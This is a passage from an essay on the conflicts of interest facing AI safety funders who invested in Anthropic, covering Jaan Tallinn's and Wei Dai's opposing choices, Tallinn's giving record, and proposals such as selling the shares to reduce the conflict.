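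He had considered a kinder explanation, that Anthropic wanted investors who would hold it to account. But as he remembered the terms, people like him would have invested through a shared company whose manager cast all the votes. When a reader asked for older evidence of his motive, he pointed to a comment he had written in 2023, before most of Anthropic's rise in value.

Wei Dai doesn't accept the argument Tallinn drew from his refusal. He doubts that anyone knows how to apply FDT to real people, and suspects that one person's decision has almost no such connection with another's. He had refused because he didn't want to appear to approve of Anthropic, take part in something he thought dangerous or become biased in its favour. Tallinn answered that he had used "FDT" loosely, to mean thinking about policies and how they would apply to people like him, and that he and Wei Dai plausibly belonged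 to the same group. But they had made opposite choices about the same round, which suggests that their decisions aren't closely connected.

The critics can make this point without FDT, because many of these investors knew each other and could have agreed to refuse. Tallinn discussed the question with Yudkowsky and Soares at about the time he invested, and says the worry about signalling approval made him hesitate. He also says that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute follow policies that go together with his own. One critic told him that the safety community should have worked together to keep another AGI lab from starting. The critic acknowledged that the community would then have alienated Anthropic's founders and lost both its influence over them and the profits. Tallinn replied that when he imagines having declined, he doesn't see that world "being obviously better".

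A lone refusal might still do some good as an example. Glover thought that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Wei Dai doesn't seem to have had much effect of this kind in 2021, when he kept his reasons private. He had formed his opinion of Amodei's views from an unpublished document and thought it would be bad manners to discuss it in public.

Someone later asked Wei Dai whether he regretted missing a 350-fold gain that he could have given away, and he said no. He finds it hard to identify people who would use money to do more good than harm, and he has often regretted his past attempts to help others with money. If he is right, the formula above is too favorable to investors, because it counts every dollar given to safety as a dollar's worth of good.

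### Where the gains have gone

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn (2020) committed to five years of giving, from 2020 to 2024. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) puts his 2024 grants at $51 million. That exceeded his commitment for the year of $42 million, which he had set at 20,000 times the year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether. In the first quarter of 2025 he made more than $4 million in grants, and he pledged at least another $10 million to that year's round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of his money.

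Little of this can have come from the AGI labs. His 1% of DeepMind brought in about £4 million when Google bought the company, enough for six or seven weeks of giving at his 2024 rate. In 2025 he still said that being unable to sell shares was a big constraint on his philanthropy. His record shows that he gives generously and keeps his pledges, but the policy's largest test will come when he can sell his Anthropic shares.

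Jacobine quotes Moskovitz and Tuna telling the *Times* that they had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety". Long before Anthropic's listing, they were giving away large sums, mostly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, so their past grants don't show what they will do with their gains from Anthropic.

One of the world's best-known advocates of earning to give invested in Anthropic through FTX. The shares made a profit of about $840 million, but that money went to FTX's creditors instead of AI safety.

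Anthropic's founders and staff could later make much larger gifts, although many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Those who do may prefer other causes, such as global health or animal welfare. Only the part of their giving that goes to AI safety counts towards *f* in the trade with the labs.

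### Paying Anthropic's critics

Some of Anthropic's early investors also fund the people who might criticise it or call for laws to restrain it. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Moskovitz and Tuna fund many AI safety groups through Coefficient Giving. One critic writes that Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest in Anthropic, which Karnofsky's wife had co-founded.

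A law that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth would cost Tallinn about $1.6 billion, or 30 years of giving at his 2024 rate. If he means to give his gains away, most of that loss would fall on the groups he funds. A charity that depends on him would then be acting against its own future income if it campaigned for such a law, even if he never tried to influence it. A newcomer to the field reported hearing from a few people that Open Philanthropy had made it harder to argue publicly for AI safety policies because it feared the effect on Anthropic. This account is second-hand and hard to check, because groups that hold back for this reason are unlikely to say so.

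However, owning part of a lab hasn't always kept funders or their organizations quiet. Tallinn already owned his shares when the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, called for a pause in 2023. Moskovitz has written several times on social media that Anthropic, and AI in general, may be moving too fast for society to control. Neither example shows how a funder would treat a campaign that seemed likely to succeed.

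Investors could reduce the conflict by making commitments in advance. Before joining, one Anthropic employee wrote down what would make them quit, and resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. A critic suggested to Tallinn that he publish his concerns about a company before investing, so that engineers thinking of working there could read them. This would also make his investment a weaker endorsement. But start-ups may not invite an investor back after he has criticised them in public.

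Selling the shares as soon as possible would do more. Some advisers to safety donors already recommend that donors sell most of their Anthropic stock, because so much of the field's future money depends on one company. But they would put the proceeds into other AI investments, so donors would still profit from faster progress. Moving the money into an ordinary fund would remove most of the conflict, though donors would have less to give if AI advances quickly.
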